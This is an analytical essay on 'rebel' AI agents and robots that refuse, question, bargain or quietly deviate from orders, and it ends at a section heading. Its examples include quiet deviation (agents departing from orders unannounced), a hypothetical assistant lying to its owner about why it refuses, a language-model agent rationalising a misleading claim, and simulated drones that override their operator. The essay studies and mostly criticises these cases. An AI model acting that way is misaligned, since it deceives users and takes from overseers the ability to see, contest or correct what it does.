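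The guide dog opposes the person it serves, so its refusal could be called paternalistic. Borenstein and Arkin distinguish two kinds of paternalism. Weak paternalism prevents people from harming themselves when they would presumably have chosen differently with more knowledge or a clearer mind. Strong paternalism protects people against their own voluntary choice, as a motorcycle helmet law does. The dog's refusal is weak paternalism, because the handler doesn't know about the car. An assistant that won't bring an alcoholic a beer is closer to strong paternalism, unless his addiction has impaired his judgement.

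An agent acting for its team can misjudge what the team wants. Aha and Coman suggest that an agent could use models of its teammates' emotions to decide whether to rebel on their behalf against an outside Interactor. Cara knows her long-time collaborators well, but a robot that infers strain from their faces might refuse overtime they wanted. Aha and Coman also mention that an agent could spread its rebellion to others through emotional contagion, which they say could be problematic. An agent that claimed to speak for its team could then create the discontent it was reporting.

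Serving a third person is hardest to reconcile with the user's authority. Borenstein and Arkin ask whether a companion robot's foremost obligation is to its owner or to society, and leave the question open. An owner might ask a capable robot to help with a burglary, which would benefit the owner at the public's expense. Borenstein and Arkin think there is arguably a case for requiring a robot to warn the authorities if it can reliably anticipate certain kinds of antisocial behaviour. Warning them would go well beyond refusing to help, and the owner might reasonably see the robot as an informer.

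### Mirsky's scale of agency

Aha and Coman sort rebellions by their subject and by who began the exchange. Mirsky instead sorts disobedience by how much the agent may decide without a human, on a scale modelled on the levels of automation for cars.

| Level | What the agent may do | Example of disobedience |
|---|---|---|
| L0, no autonomy | Follow a fixed routine | None, though a factory arm that stops because of a faulty motor may seem to disobey |
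| L1, support | Suggest changes to what a person does | A grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion |
| L2, occasional autonomy | Carry out well-defined subtasks alone | A robot vacuum cleaner refuses to go on because a small animal is in its path |
| L3, limited autonomy | Act alone in some conditions and decide when to hand over control | A surgical robot pauses a human operator's suturing because it detects unexpected bleeding |
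| L4, full autonomy under constraints | Act alone within limits, subject to human override | A warehouse robot goes through a restricted zone in an emergency |
| L5, full autonomy | Act alone in all conditions | A program that manages a farm switches to a crop outside its mission |

The scale and the 2017 framework measure different kinds of initiative. A grammar checker at L1 can begin an exchange by flagging an error, while a guide dog at L2, which has more freedom, is responding to a command when it refuses to cross. An agent's level of freedom therefore doesn't determine whether it rebels proactively or reactively.

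Mirsky's lower levels also include behaviour that opposes nobody. She counts Clippy, the Microsoft Office assistant that offered help before users asked for it, as an early form of proactive support at L1. Many users found it annoying, but offering unwanted help is not opposition. The grammar checker in the table does oppose the user, because it makes a correction the user has already rejected, whereas Mirsky says that at L1 the user still decides whether to accept a correction.

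In Aha and Coman's outward-oriented examples, the patrol robot and the nudging robots try to change what a person does by communicating. The surgical robot at L3 is a useful addition because it intervenes in the operation itself. Mirsky places the same guide dog at L2 when it refuses to move and at L3 when it pulls its handler away from an obstacle, because it then briefly takes control.

According to Mirsky, disobedience at L3 is most common in navigation, where goals and rules are clear and sensors supply reliable information in real time. Surgery, education and mental health lack these advantages. In 2025 she considered disobedience at L4 and above uncommon because it required more deliberation than current systems could manage. A year later, Muñoz-Avila and colleagues described simulated rescue vehicles that do weigh an order against other people's lives, but only with formulas written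 for one small grid.

Mirsky's account of L5, the top of the scale, conflicts with her own assumptions. An L5 agent has no instructions or constraints to override, so she says it could disobey only by rejecting its whole mission. But she assumes that every agent above L0 adheres to its persistent mission. Rejecting the mission also changes who the Interactor is. Mirsky answers the objection about programming by saying that a machine disobeys its user, not its developers, but a farm program that abandons its mission disobeys whoever set that mission. If the developers set it, the program is rebelling against the people who she says should retain ultimate control.

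## Open refusal, questioning and quiet deviation

Aha and Coman's remaining dimension, expression, divides rebellion into explicit and implicit. For example, a farm program that abandons its mission could tell the farmer, or it could sow a different crop without telling him. Other researchers have since used "implicit" to mean something else.

### Two meanings of "implicit"

For Aha and Coman, explicit rebellion is expressed outwardly, as when little Cara says no with visible anger. Their example of implicit rebellion is the line experiment, in which Cara protests by giving a different answer from the majority, without directly refusing or criticising anything.

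Boggs and colleagues summarise the same dimension differently, calling rebellion explicit if it is visible and implicit if the agent keeps its disagreement to itself. They class their own drone's rebellion as explicit because the drone tells its operator that it wants to drop a goal and stops working towards it. By this test, Cara's answer in the line experiment is also explicit, since everyone in the room hears it.

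An outside observer can detect the voiced kind of implicit rebellion by comparing what the agent says with what the others say, but a different answer is not always rebellion. If four programs find no tumour in a scan and a fifth finds one, the fifth may be resisting the majority, or it may never have received the other answers. The comparison also misses an agent that disagrees but gives the majority's answer anyway.

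The internal reading covers that last case, but only someone with access to the program's memory can detect it. When the drone that Boggs and colleagues built objects to a goal, it marks the goal in memory and stores the reason, such as that the spray would kill native plants. If a variant of the drone made the mark and then sprayed without sending a message, its operator would see an obedient drone, but an engineer who later read the memory would find the objection. If a program doesn't store its reasons in readable form, there is no practical way to test for this kind of objection.

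It is also doubtful that unexpressed disagreement counts as rebellion. Aha and Coman say that carrying out a rebellion consists of expressing it, so an agent that disagrees silently and obeys hasn't yet rebelled.

Neither reading fits an agent that says nothing and does something different. Unlike Cara in the line experiment, a drone that takes an unexpected detour voices no opinion, but its disagreement isn't purely internal either, because it has changed the route. Anyone watching can see the detour, but the drone isn't using it to tell them anything. Such cases need their own name, quiet deviation, which means departing from the assigned course of action without announcing it.

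### From a question to a silent detour

Aha and Coman use "rebellion" for everything from reluctance to refusal, which an agent can express in words, non-verbal signals or behaviour. They don't rank these forms, but the table ranks them by how much each lets the Interactor decide.

| Form | Example | What the Interactor can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for clarification | A delivery drone asks whether its operator wants the direct route even though it crosses water | Decide as before, knowing one more fact |
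| Voicing reluctance | A robot protests about a task but is willing to do it | Insist, after hearing the objection |
| Bargaining | A drone objects to spraying a weed and suggests other goals | Pick one of the alternatives or insist |
| Refusing | A robot says that it won't walk off an edge | Argue, or find someone else |
| Physically resisting | A hand-held tool won't release a tile over the wrong place | Do the job without the tool |
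| Quiet deviation | A robot says "OK, boss" and never brings the beer | Nothing, until he notices |

A question is a mild objection only if the agent has a reason against the order. A drone that asks for the address again because it misheard isn't rebelling.

Bargaining demands more of an agent than refusing. When the drone that Boggs and colleagues built objects to a goal, it sends a message giving its reason and any acceptable goals it could generate. They also imagine a person in danger who orders a robot to incapacitate an attacker. A robot that isn't allowed to harm people could offer to get the person to safety instead, but it would first have to work out that the person wants to be safe, which the order doesn't mention.

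The agents that Muñoz-Avila and colleagues built belong in the lower half of the table. Their Nonadaptive drone refuses to enter a hazard zone by stopping before it and waiting for a new command, so the user can still decide what happens next. But the drone sends no message, and in their simulation a drone that has run out of energy also stops moving. A user who sees a stationary drone therefore can't tell from its behaviour whether it is refusing the route or has run out of energy.

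The Adaptive drone deviates quietly, replanning around the zone without telling the user, who expected a shortest path. It sits at the strong end of the table, although it keeps the user's goal and may fly only a few squares out of its way. The cowardly treasure hunter is just as silent when it gives up on gold because a monster is standing on it, but its user doesn't get what he asked for. The table therefore ranks agents by how they express rebellion, and a designer has to judge separately how far an agent has departed from the order.

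### Protest with and without a voice

Voicing reluctance works only if people respond to it. Briggs and Scheutz (2014), in *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior*, tested whether a humanoid robot could dissuade people from having it topple towers. The robot's verbal refusals and displays of distress significantly affected what people did.

In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues (2014) had participants command either a humanoid or a non-humanoid robot, both of which protested verbally. The humanoid shape made no significant difference to what people did or how much agency they ascribed to the robot. The researchers call their results initial, and a non-significant difference doesn't rule out that a small humanoid might sway people because it looks like a child or a pet.

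In 2015 Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz tested the remaining factor, the robot's voice, by comparing spoken and unspoken protest in the same kind of task. The robot's objections grew more intense as it repeated them. They concluded that protest is useful when it is put into words, but that the words needn't be spoken, so a robot without a voice can still object, perhaps in text. This is convenient for drones and warehouse machines, which often have no face and no need to talk.

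Using towers limits how well these results generalize. Nobody gets hurt when a robot knocks one over, so participants lose very little by giving in, and a commander with a mission to finish might be harder to sway. The experiments also measure whether people give way, not whether the robot has a good reason, so a robot with no reason at all might do just as well if its distress were convincing.

### A tool that resists the hand

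The hand-held tool, which Aha and Coman retrospectively classify as a rebel, objects through its behaviour. *The design and evaluation of a cooperative handheld robot* (Gregg-Smith and Mayol-Cuevas, 2015) describes a light device that the user holds like any other tool. It has knowledge of the task and a cable-driven tip that can move in four independent ways.

In an R&D World account of the work, Mayol-Cuevas distinguishes three levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the tool does nothing by itself. A semi-autonomous tool advises the user but doesn't act. A fully autonomous one also acts, and can correct a wrong action or refuse to perform it. Gregg-Smith and Mayol-Cuevas tested the levels on two tasks: picking up and dropping tiles to form a pattern, and aiming the tool in three dimensions for simulated painting. They used a repeated-measures analysis, which compares the same people under different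 conditions, to see whether more autonomy improved performance or made the task feel less demanding.

Users tended to prefer the more autonomous tool, and it made them more efficient, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Robotic Tools Understand What You Want to Do, Help You Do It*. Everyone preferred the automatic mode for painting, but opinions on tiling were split because some people liked having more control over where the tiles went.

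Users also complained that the tool wouldn't go where they wanted, and they thought it had made a mistake when it chose a different pixel to paint from the one they had in mind. These problems were worst in the semi-autonomous mode. Although the tool only gives advice, it does so by pointing, which may feel like interference to the person holding it. Gregg-Smith and Mayol-Cuevas suggested making the tool more predictable and improving its model of the user's intention. The University of Bristol group returned to the problem in 2019 with *Rebellion and Obedience*, which covers predicting intention via frustration.

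When a tool physically resists, the user feels it at once but has to guess why. In tiling the guess is easy, because the pattern determines where each tile goes. In painting, more than one choice of next pixel can be reasonable, so a tool that resists the user's choice without explanation seems stubborn.

The study doesn't show that people like being refused, because it varied the tool's autonomy as a whole. An autonomous tool does much of the work as well as blocking errors, so users may have liked the help and tolerated the refusals. One user felt less responsible for the result in autonomous mode because a mistake would be "the robot's fault". Gregg-Smith and Mayol-Cuevas point out that this isn't entirely true, since the user still has a large effect on the tool's performance.

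### Sincere and deceptive counternarratives

To choose its words, a rebelling agent needs what Coman and Aha call counternarrative intelligence, the ability to produce and use alternative narratives that support, express or justify its rebellion, "either sincerely or deceptively".

The narrative is an alternative to one that somebody already believes. In episode 5, Cara's supervisor may believe that the product is ready and that she is holding up the release. If she only refused to work, he could go on believing that. Cara's account is that the product has a flaw that could endanger its users. To do the same, a machine would need some model of what the Interactor believes, like the one the patrol robot uses to work out that its partner has forgotten the new orders.

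A sincere counternarrative gives the agent's actual reason for rebelling, but it can still be tactful. Aha and Coman expect a rebel agent to consider how to frame a refusal so that it doesn't jeopardise a long collaboration. For example, Cara can tell her manager that her team is under strain without adding that he plans badly.

In a deceptive counternarrative, the AI gives a reason other than its real one because it expects that reason to work better. Suppose the household assistant that won't bring its alcoholic owner a beer expects an argument, so it tells him there is none left. The lie disguises a moral objection as an inability, which few people would dispute. He gives up, as the assistant wanted, but he also loses the chance to say that the beer was for a guest.

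The deception also harms honest explanations, which help the owner only if he can trust them. Once he finds a bottle behind the milk, he has no reason to believe the assistant the next time it says something has run out, even if that is true.

Deception is sometimes appropriate. A thief in a computer game who tells the player that the vault is empty is a better character for it, and the player knows that game characters may lie. Deception is much harder to defend in a machine that people rely on for information. Refusing and deceiving also require some of the same skills. Aha and Coman say that an agent needs negotiation skills to deliver a convincing and prosocial "no", and one of the papers they cite for such skills is titled *The Misrepresentation Game*.

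The line between sincerity and deception can also blur in an agent's own reasoning. *Trilemma* (2026) describes agents built on language models that claim tasks for the people they represent. In one case, an agent can claim a task for Carol only by saying something false or misleading, revealing a confidential reason, or refusing to explain. It has read a private message in which Carol calls herself "substantially underprepared" for the task. In its reasoning, the agent first admits that presenting her as a strong candidate would contradict this, then concludes that "it's not a lie". *Trilemma* calls this motivated reasoning. The agent isn't rebelling, but a rebel agent that justified a refusal this way would give a false account that it had labelled as honest in its own reasoning.

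Planning programs have an advantage here because a designer can tie the explanation to the decision. When a directive in R-HTN returns True and the program changes its route, the directive is the reason for the change, regardless of any explanation the program gives later. An explanation generated from a record of that test would necessarily give the actual reason. If a separate component were designed to write persuasive explanations, an engineer would have to check them against the record.

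### The duty to explain

Dannenhauer and colleagues argue that rebellion makes an agent less predictable to those who work with it, and that any agent that can rebel should therefore be able to explain its behaviour.

An agent that can rebel also needs to explain its ordinary replanning, since otherwise the operator can't tell it from rebellion. Dannenhauer and colleagues illustrate this with a version of their delivery drone example in which the operator knows that the drone avoids flying over water. A fire blocks the drone's way round a lake, so it turns back and goes round the other side. The detour leaves it short of fuel, so it flies home across the water. The operator, who can't see the fire, might conclude that the drone had gone to collect a second package. Dannenhauer and colleagues add that an operator who knows that an agent can rebel is more likely to blame rebellion for anything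 unexpected.

The agent must keep a trace of its decisions so that it can answer questions about them. Dannenhauer and colleagues imagine an operator who first asks a general question, such as why the agent abandoned its goal, and learns that it found a discrepancy it couldn't resolve. The operator then asks why it couldn't, and the answer might be that one necessary action was impossible. An agent may change its goals many times over thousands of actions, and Dannenhauer and colleagues leave open how many rejected plans it should store as evidence.

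A refusal is harder to explain than a change of route. Ideally the agent would show that no acceptable plan for the goal exists, but in general it can't prove this. Dannenhauer and colleagues suggest that the human could propose other plans for the agent to examine. Boggs and colleagues add that an action can have both good and bad effects. Their drone sprays some weeds even though native plants will die, so "a native plant would die" doesn't fully explain why it refuses to spray another weed. A full explanation would have to compare the harm with the benefit, which they leave to future work. Briggs, Williams and colleagues, in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, describe even the dialogues in which robots reject spoken commands as still rudimentary.

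Slavkovik and colleagues take what they call a stronger position, that enabling machines to refuse is meaningless without enabling them to give considered reasons that justify the refusal. They make such reasons a necessary part of responsible non-compliance. The reasons should be open to refutation and suited to the kind of refusal. A refusal on safety grounds needs a safety analysis, and one based on a norm should cite the norm and the reasons for it. The user can then judge whether the machine is right, whether it would be sensible to override it, and what liability they would incur by doing so.

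Slavkovik and colleagues go too far in calling refusal without reasons "meaningless". A guide dog that won't step into the road gives no reasons, yet its refusal may save the handler's life, and the hand-held tool prevents misplaced tiles without explanation. Their point about responsibility is stronger, because a designer who builds a robot that refuses can usually also build in a way for it to give its reasons, which a dog can't do. In an emergency, the robot may have to stop before it explains why.

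### Nothing to contest

Quiet deviation can satisfy the demand that Dannenhauer and colleagues make while defeating its purpose. In the simpler case, where the operator doesn't know that the drone avoids water, the drone can explain its detour if she asks, but she has to notice the detour first. The drone has no reason to mention it because it doesn't know that she expected a direct flight. Dannenhauer and colleagues write that it executes its plan "without knowing that it was rebelling". To mention the detour unprompted, it would need to represent what she expects as well as what she ordered.

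Her questions may not help much either. When she asks whether that was the most efficient plan, the drone answers yes, and adds that it was the most direct route given its preferences. The answer is honest, but an operator who doesn't know about the preferences could conclude that no shorter route existed. She learns the real reason only when she asks why it didn't fly over the water.

Quiet deviation fails the standard that Slavkovik and colleagues set. In their account, a machine that won't comply acknowledges the command, says that it refuses, and gives grounds that the user might refute. An agent that quietly does something else skips all of this, so its user has no claim to dispute and no occasion to insist. The robot that says "OK, boss" and brings no beer is worse, because it accepts the command and later confirms the deviation to its owner without justifying it.

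The Adaptive drone also fails this standard, which seems harsh when it has moved one square to the left and is still on its way. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues designed their drones for users who have too many vehicles to watch, and a stream of messages about small detours would add to their workload. Dannenhauer and colleagues also see a danger in humans questioning every minor variance, but they warn that someone left with tens or hundreds of unanswered questions at the end of a mission may decide the robot is untrustworthy and stop using it.

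A sensible compromise would be for the agent to log small detours and send a message whenever it gives up something the user asked for. The treasure hunter would then have to report that it was leaving the guarded gold behind, and a drone would have to report a destination it wouldn't enter.

Such messages would be easy to generate in R-HTN. The directive that returned True gives the reason for the detour, and the task list shows what the drone is still trying to do. Together they are enough to produce the message "Drone 3 has turned left to avoid hazard zone 7 and is still flying to the pink square."

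Muñoz-Avila and colleagues plan to adopt three requirements from Mirsky's article, which are that a disobedient agent should be transparent, justifiable and controllable. The message about drone 3 makes the detour transparent, but justifies it only to a user who agrees that hazard zones are worth avoiding. A user who wanted the drone to photograph the storm would disagree, and she could have control over the detour only if she received the message before the drone turned.

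## The stages of a rebellion and who has the last word

The earlier an agent objects, the more the other party can still change. Aha and Coman divide a rebellion into four stages: pre-rebellion, rebellion deliberation, rebellion execution and post-rebellion. Cara's sixth episode, in which she refuses a task that would strain her team, goes through all four.

### Cara's refusal from start to finish

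Pre-rebellion covers whatever leads up to the refusal. For Cara it goes back to when she started working with her teammates, because working with them taught her what strain looks like in them. An agent's progress towards rebellion can show in its behaviour, so an alert manager might see the refusal coming. For instance, Cara may have stopped volunteering her team for extra work. She can also decide at this stage how to word a possible "no".

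In deliberation, Cara weighs her motivating and supporting factors. Aha and Coman have her ask, "Are my teammates under too much strain to handle an additional task?" Deliberation is any episode, before or during the refusal, in which the agent decides whether to start or stop rebelling, rather than a separate period between the other stages. Cara may deliberate when her manager describes the task, and again while she is objecting, if he offers to move the deadline.

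Execution begins when something triggers the rebellion, and in this stage the agent expresses it. Post-rebellion covers what the agent does after the other party reacts. If the manager insists, Cara can repeat her refusal or drop it, and either way she has to maintain their working relationship. Aha and Coman compare their stages to William Ury's advice on how to refuse something, which is to prepare the "no", deliver it and follow through.

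They add that stages can overlap or be missing. Quiet deviation usually has no post-rebellion stage, because users can't react to a detour they haven't noticed. The weed-spraying drones that Boggs and colleagues built have no pre-rebellion stage. The paper attributes this to the drones being reactive, but that can't be the whole reason, since Cara's refusal is also reactive and has a very long pre-rebellion stage. A better reason is that the drones don't start deliberating until an order arrives.

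### Where emotion comes in

Psychologists consider emotion, especially anger, one of the main factors in human protest. Aha and Coman ask whether a machine's rebellion should be emotional too. AI researchers have worked on programs that display emotion, that model human emotion, or that use something like emotion in processes such as learning.

Displayed emotion and modelled emotion bear on different stages of a rebellion. A robot can look reluctant before a refusal, distressed during it and relieved afterwards. A modelled emotion belongs in deliberation, where it counts as a factor for or against rebelling. A robot may look distressed without having a variable for distress, and a program may keep a discontent score without displaying it.

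*When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a benchmark for robot refusals. In one scenario, a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot can refuse by expressing worry ("I'm worried this is unsafe"), or it can say that it can't lift the crate safely and offer to fetch a dolly. Participants rate each response from 1 to 7 on qualities such as appropriateness and perceived empathy.

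The benchmark also includes a rule that refuses whenever the estimated risk exceeds a fixed threshold, regardless of anyone's feelings. A robot running that rule could say "I'm worried" or offer a dolly, but "I'm worried" would claim a feeling it doesn't have. Offering a dolly avoids that false claim and also gets the crate moved.

### An operator who insists and a drone that persists

*The Ideal Rebellion*, by Boggs and colleagues, is mostly about what happens after a drone objects to spraying a weed. If the operator insists on the original order, the drone has the final say, because it is the one acting in the field. Both sides remember the outcome, so an operator who accepts an objection won't give that drone the same goal again, and a drone that gives in won't object to that goal again.

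The experiment put five drones and one operator on a 10-by-10 grid. The researchers varied four things:

- plants covered 10, 20 or 40 per cent of the squares;
- there were 0.5, 1 or 1.5 endangered plants for every invasive one;
- the operator's "resolve", the probability of rejecting an objection, was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1;
- the drones' "rebelliousness" took the same five values.

The name "rebelliousness" is misleading, because the paper defines it as the probability that a drone gives in when the operator insists, so a drone with a rebelliousness of 1 always obeys in the end. "Chance of giving in" is clearer.

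Boggs and colleagues ran each combination three times and measured the share of invasive plants destroyed and the share of endangered plants still alive. Raising the operator's resolve from 0 to 1 increased the share of invasive plants destroyed and reduced the share of endangered plants surviving, each by about 60 percentage points. Raising the drones' chance of giving in from 0 to 1 moved both measures in the same directions, but by only about 20 points.

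The operator therefore mattered about three times as much as the drones, although the drones had the final say. Boggs and colleagues explain that a drone's stubbornness comes into play only if the operator rejects its objection. This is true, but the reverse is also true: the operator's resolve has an effect only if the drone is willing to give in. If the operator insists with probability *r* and the drone gives in with probability *q*, a disputed order goes ahead with probability

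*r* × *q*

which treats the two sides identically. Something else in the simulation must account for the gap. One possibility is that an operator who accepts an objection also accepts a replacement goal, whereas an operator who meets a stubborn drone still wants the weed gone and has four other drones to ask.

Whether persistence helps depends on how the mission is scored. The paper combines endangered plants saved and invasive plants destroyed into a single score and tries three weightings. Suppose that drones that never give in save 20 points more of the endangered plants than drones that always do, but destroy 20 points fewer of the invasive ones. With equal weights the gain and loss cancel, and the experiment did find that persistence made no difference under that weighting. If endangered plants count double, persisting gains 40 points and loses 20, and if invasive plants count double,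 the figures are reversed.

Boggs and colleagues had expected to find an ideal amount of rebellion, but the trade-off is so even that the ideal seems to be either always persisting or always giving in. They conclude that a drone should estimate the operator's resolve and the mission's criteria, then choose how much to rebel. But a drone that knew the criteria would hardly need to make that choice, since it could apply them to each weed.

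### Which refusals a user can override

In that simulation, the machine has the last word on everything. Slavkovik and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on responsibly non-compliant machines, instead let the reason for refusing determine who has the last word.

When a machine receives a command, it checks first whether the command is feasible, then whether it is safe, then whether it breaks a legal or ethical norm, and finally whether carrying it out would be efficient. If the command fails a check, the machine refuses and gives its reasons. The user may then try to override the refusal, which starts another round of deliberation. The feasibility check differs from the others because a machine may discover that it can't do a task only by trying and failing, without being able to identify the cause.

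Running all four checks on every command would be slow, so the paper outlines three ways for a machine to decide when to run them. A designer can give the machine a fixed list of commands to refuse, defined by the situation, the task or the person asking. The machine can run the checks only when a threshold is reached, such as a low battery. Or it can start by checking commands at random and learn which kinds tend to cause trouble. The fixed list is the easiest to justify to a user but the least robust.

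Their table says which refusals the user can override:

| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task isn't feasible | No |
| It is unsafe for the user | Yes |
| It is unsafe for the surroundings, including other people | No |
| It is unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| It is inefficient | In an emergency |

To override a refusal, the user must show authorisation and agree to assume liability. If the objection is ethical or legal, the user must also take part in a structured dialogue and understand that a norm will be broken. Slavkovik and colleagues do not specify what would end the dialogue.

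Holding someone responsible for an override is an older idea. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, designed an adviser for armed robots that may refuse to fire on ethical grounds. An operator could override a refusal only by explicitly accepting responsibility for the override.

The table's two safety rows about people are based on consent. A surgeon may judge a risky approach necessary and a robot may disagree, and Slavkovik and colleagues think an objection made to protect the person giving the command should be open to challenge. Workers near an industrial robot, by contrast, haven't agreed to any risk and can't order the machine to stop. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) supports letting people challenge objections made for their own protection. Its example is a robot that has to allow or prohibit popsicles for a user with diabetes,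 and it warns that consistently overriding users' preferences makes them feel controlled. But it says carers should be able to override too, so for a vulnerable user the table would also need to specify whose override counts.

A robot guide dog that refuses to step in front of a car doesn't fit the table. The danger is mainly to its handler, so according to the table he should be able to override the refusal. But Slavkovik and colleagues discuss this example and say the human should have no choice, because complying would lead to serious harm. Consent may reconcile the two positions. A handler who doesn't know about the car hasn't accepted the risk of being hit, and a robot, unlike a dog, can tell him about it. If he still wants to go, letting him override the refusal is consistent with the table but hard to accept.

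*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) holds that automation must always allow the user to override it, which would remove every "no" from the table. It cites the Boeing 737 Max as a warning, because the plane's software kept pushing the nose down while the pilots fought to regain control. This case is a serious problem for the row on other people's safety, which would let software ignore the pilots' commands if it mistook them for a danger to the passengers. Slavkovik and colleagues accept that machines are sometimes wrong, but this row doesn't allow for such mistakes.

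### The U-turn to the hospital

According to the table, the passenger on her way to hospital can force her robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn because the taxi objects on legal grounds. She acknowledges that the turn is illegal, accepts liability, and argues her case.

Arguing takes time she doesn't have. The result also depends on which row the taxi uses. On an empty street the U-turn is only illegal, but with traffic coming it endangers other people, and then she can't override the refusal however ill she is. Many traffic laws exist to protect other road users, so the taxi will often have to choose between the two rows.

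A passenger who wants the same turn just to save time can also override the refusal, on the same terms. Oddly, a passenger needs an emergency to make the taxi risk damaging itself or disrupt its schedule, but not to make it break the law.

The alternative is for the taxi to recognise the emergency itself. Mirsky suggests that a vehicle with strict speed limits might choose to break them if a passenger is having a medical crisis. This would help an unconscious passenger who can't consent. Arkin and colleagues distrust letting a machine set aside its own rules, since it raises the question of who is responsible, and they reserve that decision for humans. They were writing about weapons, where a mistaken exception can kill somebody, so their argument is weaker for a speed limit on an open road.

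A person outside the vehicle could also have the final say. In December 2025 a woman gave birth in a Waymo robotaxi on her way to a San Francisco hospital. According to Fortune (2025), the company's rider support team detected "unusual activity", called her and alerted the emergency services, but the taxi reached the hospital first. Nobody had to override the car, but a support worker would be better placed than a woman in labour to decide whether it should break a traffic law.

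### The phishing emails

The second test is the assistant that refuses to write and send phishing emails. Its objection is ethical and presumably also legal, and the table lists "yes" for both. A user who understands that the emails are wrong, accepts liability and gets through the dialogue can have the assistant send them.

Slavkovik and colleagues defend the general rule by treating machines as tools that extend a person's will, so a person should be able to require a machine to violate norms. They also order their normative and practical examples by how acceptable it would be for a person to reject the machine's refusal, from least to most acceptable. Taken literally, this order makes it more acceptable to insist on the phishing emails than on the drive to hospital, and most people would surely disagree.

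The conditions for overriding are also easiest for the wrong person to meet. A fraudster knows exactly which norm he is breaking, and he can readily accept liability if he expects not to be caught or has given a false name. A hesitant employee whose boss told her to send a message she hasn't thought much about is more likely to stop.

An ethical objection that the user can override protects people from users who are careless, hurried or unsure. It may also leave a record of who insisted, which could deter a user whose identity the system has verified. It does very little against a determined user. A human assistant, by contrast, can keep refusing, so a fraudster has to find another assistant.

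Some lawyers want machines to be able to do the same. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) define law-following AI as agents designed to refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal means, and include a proposal to require such designs in certain settings. These lawyers fear "AI henchmen", agents that would break the law for whoever controls them. *Law-Following AI* argues that AI agents working for the government without such a design may be much more willing than human employees to follow unlawful orders. One reason, according to an article on Lawfare, is that the threat of criminal punishment restrains human subordinates, but AI agents have no innate fear of it.

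Under the override table, an official could order an agent to search citizens' private records unlawfully and then accept liability. Nobody's physical safety is at stake, so the row on danger to others may not apply. If the official is immune from prosecution, accepting liability has no practical consequence.

Requiring a second person to sign off would help, because a fraudster working alone couldn't meet that condition, though a gang could. Arkin explained in Communications of the ACM that when his robot reports that it can't engage a target and the operator insists, the system gives its reasons and then requires two humans to sign off.

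A more thorough fix would extend the consent argument beyond physical danger, since people who receive phishing emails haven't agreed to the risk any more than workers beside an industrial robot have. If any harm to a third party ruled out an override, the assistant would never send the emails, and the passenger could still have her U-turn on an empty street. But the taxi would still have to judge whether the street was empty, and the passenger couldn't overrule it even if she could see that it was wrong.

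## Sorting cases by all the dimensions together

Expression, focus and initiation each have two values, so combining them gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 types of rebellion. Aha and Coman don't set out all eight, but they name two combinations, non-compliance and non-conformity. Each covers two of the eight because it doesn't specify expression. Sorting real cases into the eight types is a way to test the scheme. If it works, most cases should clearly fit one type, and they shouldn't all fit the same one.

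### Cara's episodes

Aha and Coman label only two of the seven episodes on every dimension. Their labels are in italics in the table, and the other labels come from applying their definitions.

| Episode | Expression | Focus | Initiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Says no to her parents | *Explicit* | *Inward* | *Reactive* |
| 2. Argues with the director about her lines | Explicit | Inward | Reactive |
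| 3. Gives her own answer in the line experiment | *Implicit* | *Inward* | *Proactive* |
| 4. Would rather not take a new position | Explicit | Inward | Reactive |
| 5. Stops work unless her supervisor delays the release | Explicit | Inward and outward | *Proactive* |
| 6. Refuses a task that would strain her team | Explicit | Inward | Reactive |
| 7. Leads a protest campaign | Explicit | *Outward* | *Proactive* |

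Episodes 4 and 6 are easy to classify as reactive, because somebody offers Cara a job or a task and she turns it down. The classification of Episode 2 depends on how the argument started. It is reactive if the director told her how to say a line and she objected, but proactive if she came to rehearsal with a complaint about the way they had been doing the scene.

Episode 5 has two entries for focus because Aha and Coman don't specify whether to classify it by Cara's refusal to work or by her aim of delaying the release. Sorting by aim would make episode 5 outward, which seems right for strikes and other conditional refusals. But then episode 6 might have to become outward too, if Cara is refusing in order to make her manager stop overloading her team.

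### Machines that refuse, stop or go round

The robot that wouldn't walk off an edge belongs with the small child in episode 1. Aha and Coman class it as non-compliance, and it is explicit because the robot says it can't go on. Boggs and colleagues put their weed-spraying drone in the same cell. They call it inward-oriented because the drone changes its own behaviour rather than trying to change the operator's, and reactive because it objects only after receiving a goal.

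They also describe a second kind of case, in which one drone warns another that it is about to kill an endangered plant. They call the warning proactive, and it is also outward-oriented because it concerns another agent's behaviour. However, the drone that receives the warning is hardly an opponent, since it only lacked a fact. The operator loses, because the warning incites the second drone to rebel against him. The grid has no category for incitement.

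Aha and Coman cite the hand-held tool as an example of behavioural expression but don't assign it a type. Its rebellion is explicit, since the user feels the resistance. It is inward and reactive if the rebellion is the tool's refusal to release a tile, but outward if the tool is objecting to where the user is putting the tile. Boggs and colleagues note that the tool and its user share a goal, the finished pattern. This supports the outward reading, because the tool is defending the pattern against the user's mistake.

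Muñoz-Avila and colleagues don't classify their R-HTN drones by the three dimensions. The Nonadaptive drone, which stops before a hazard zone, looks explicit, inward and reactive because it visibly stops carrying out an order. But hazard zones in the simulation can jump onto a route after the user gives the order, and a drone that stops for a new hazard is arguably raising a problem of its own, which would make the rebellion proactive. So the same program would rebel reactively when the zones stay still and, on this reading, often proactively when they move.

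The Adaptive drone, which replans around the zone without a message, fits "implicit, inward, reactive" best, but only because it never states an objection.

The dutiful rescue agent is even harder to place. When it goes around a hazard on the way to John, it resembles the Adaptive drone. When it collects Max after saving John, it does something nobody ordered, but it isn't objecting to anything and the user is no worse off. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues count this agent as a moral rebel, but rescuing Max isn't rebellion under the 2017 definition. Since one agent can produce several types in a single mission, the grid sorts episodes rather than agents.

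### Betrayal, revenge and justice

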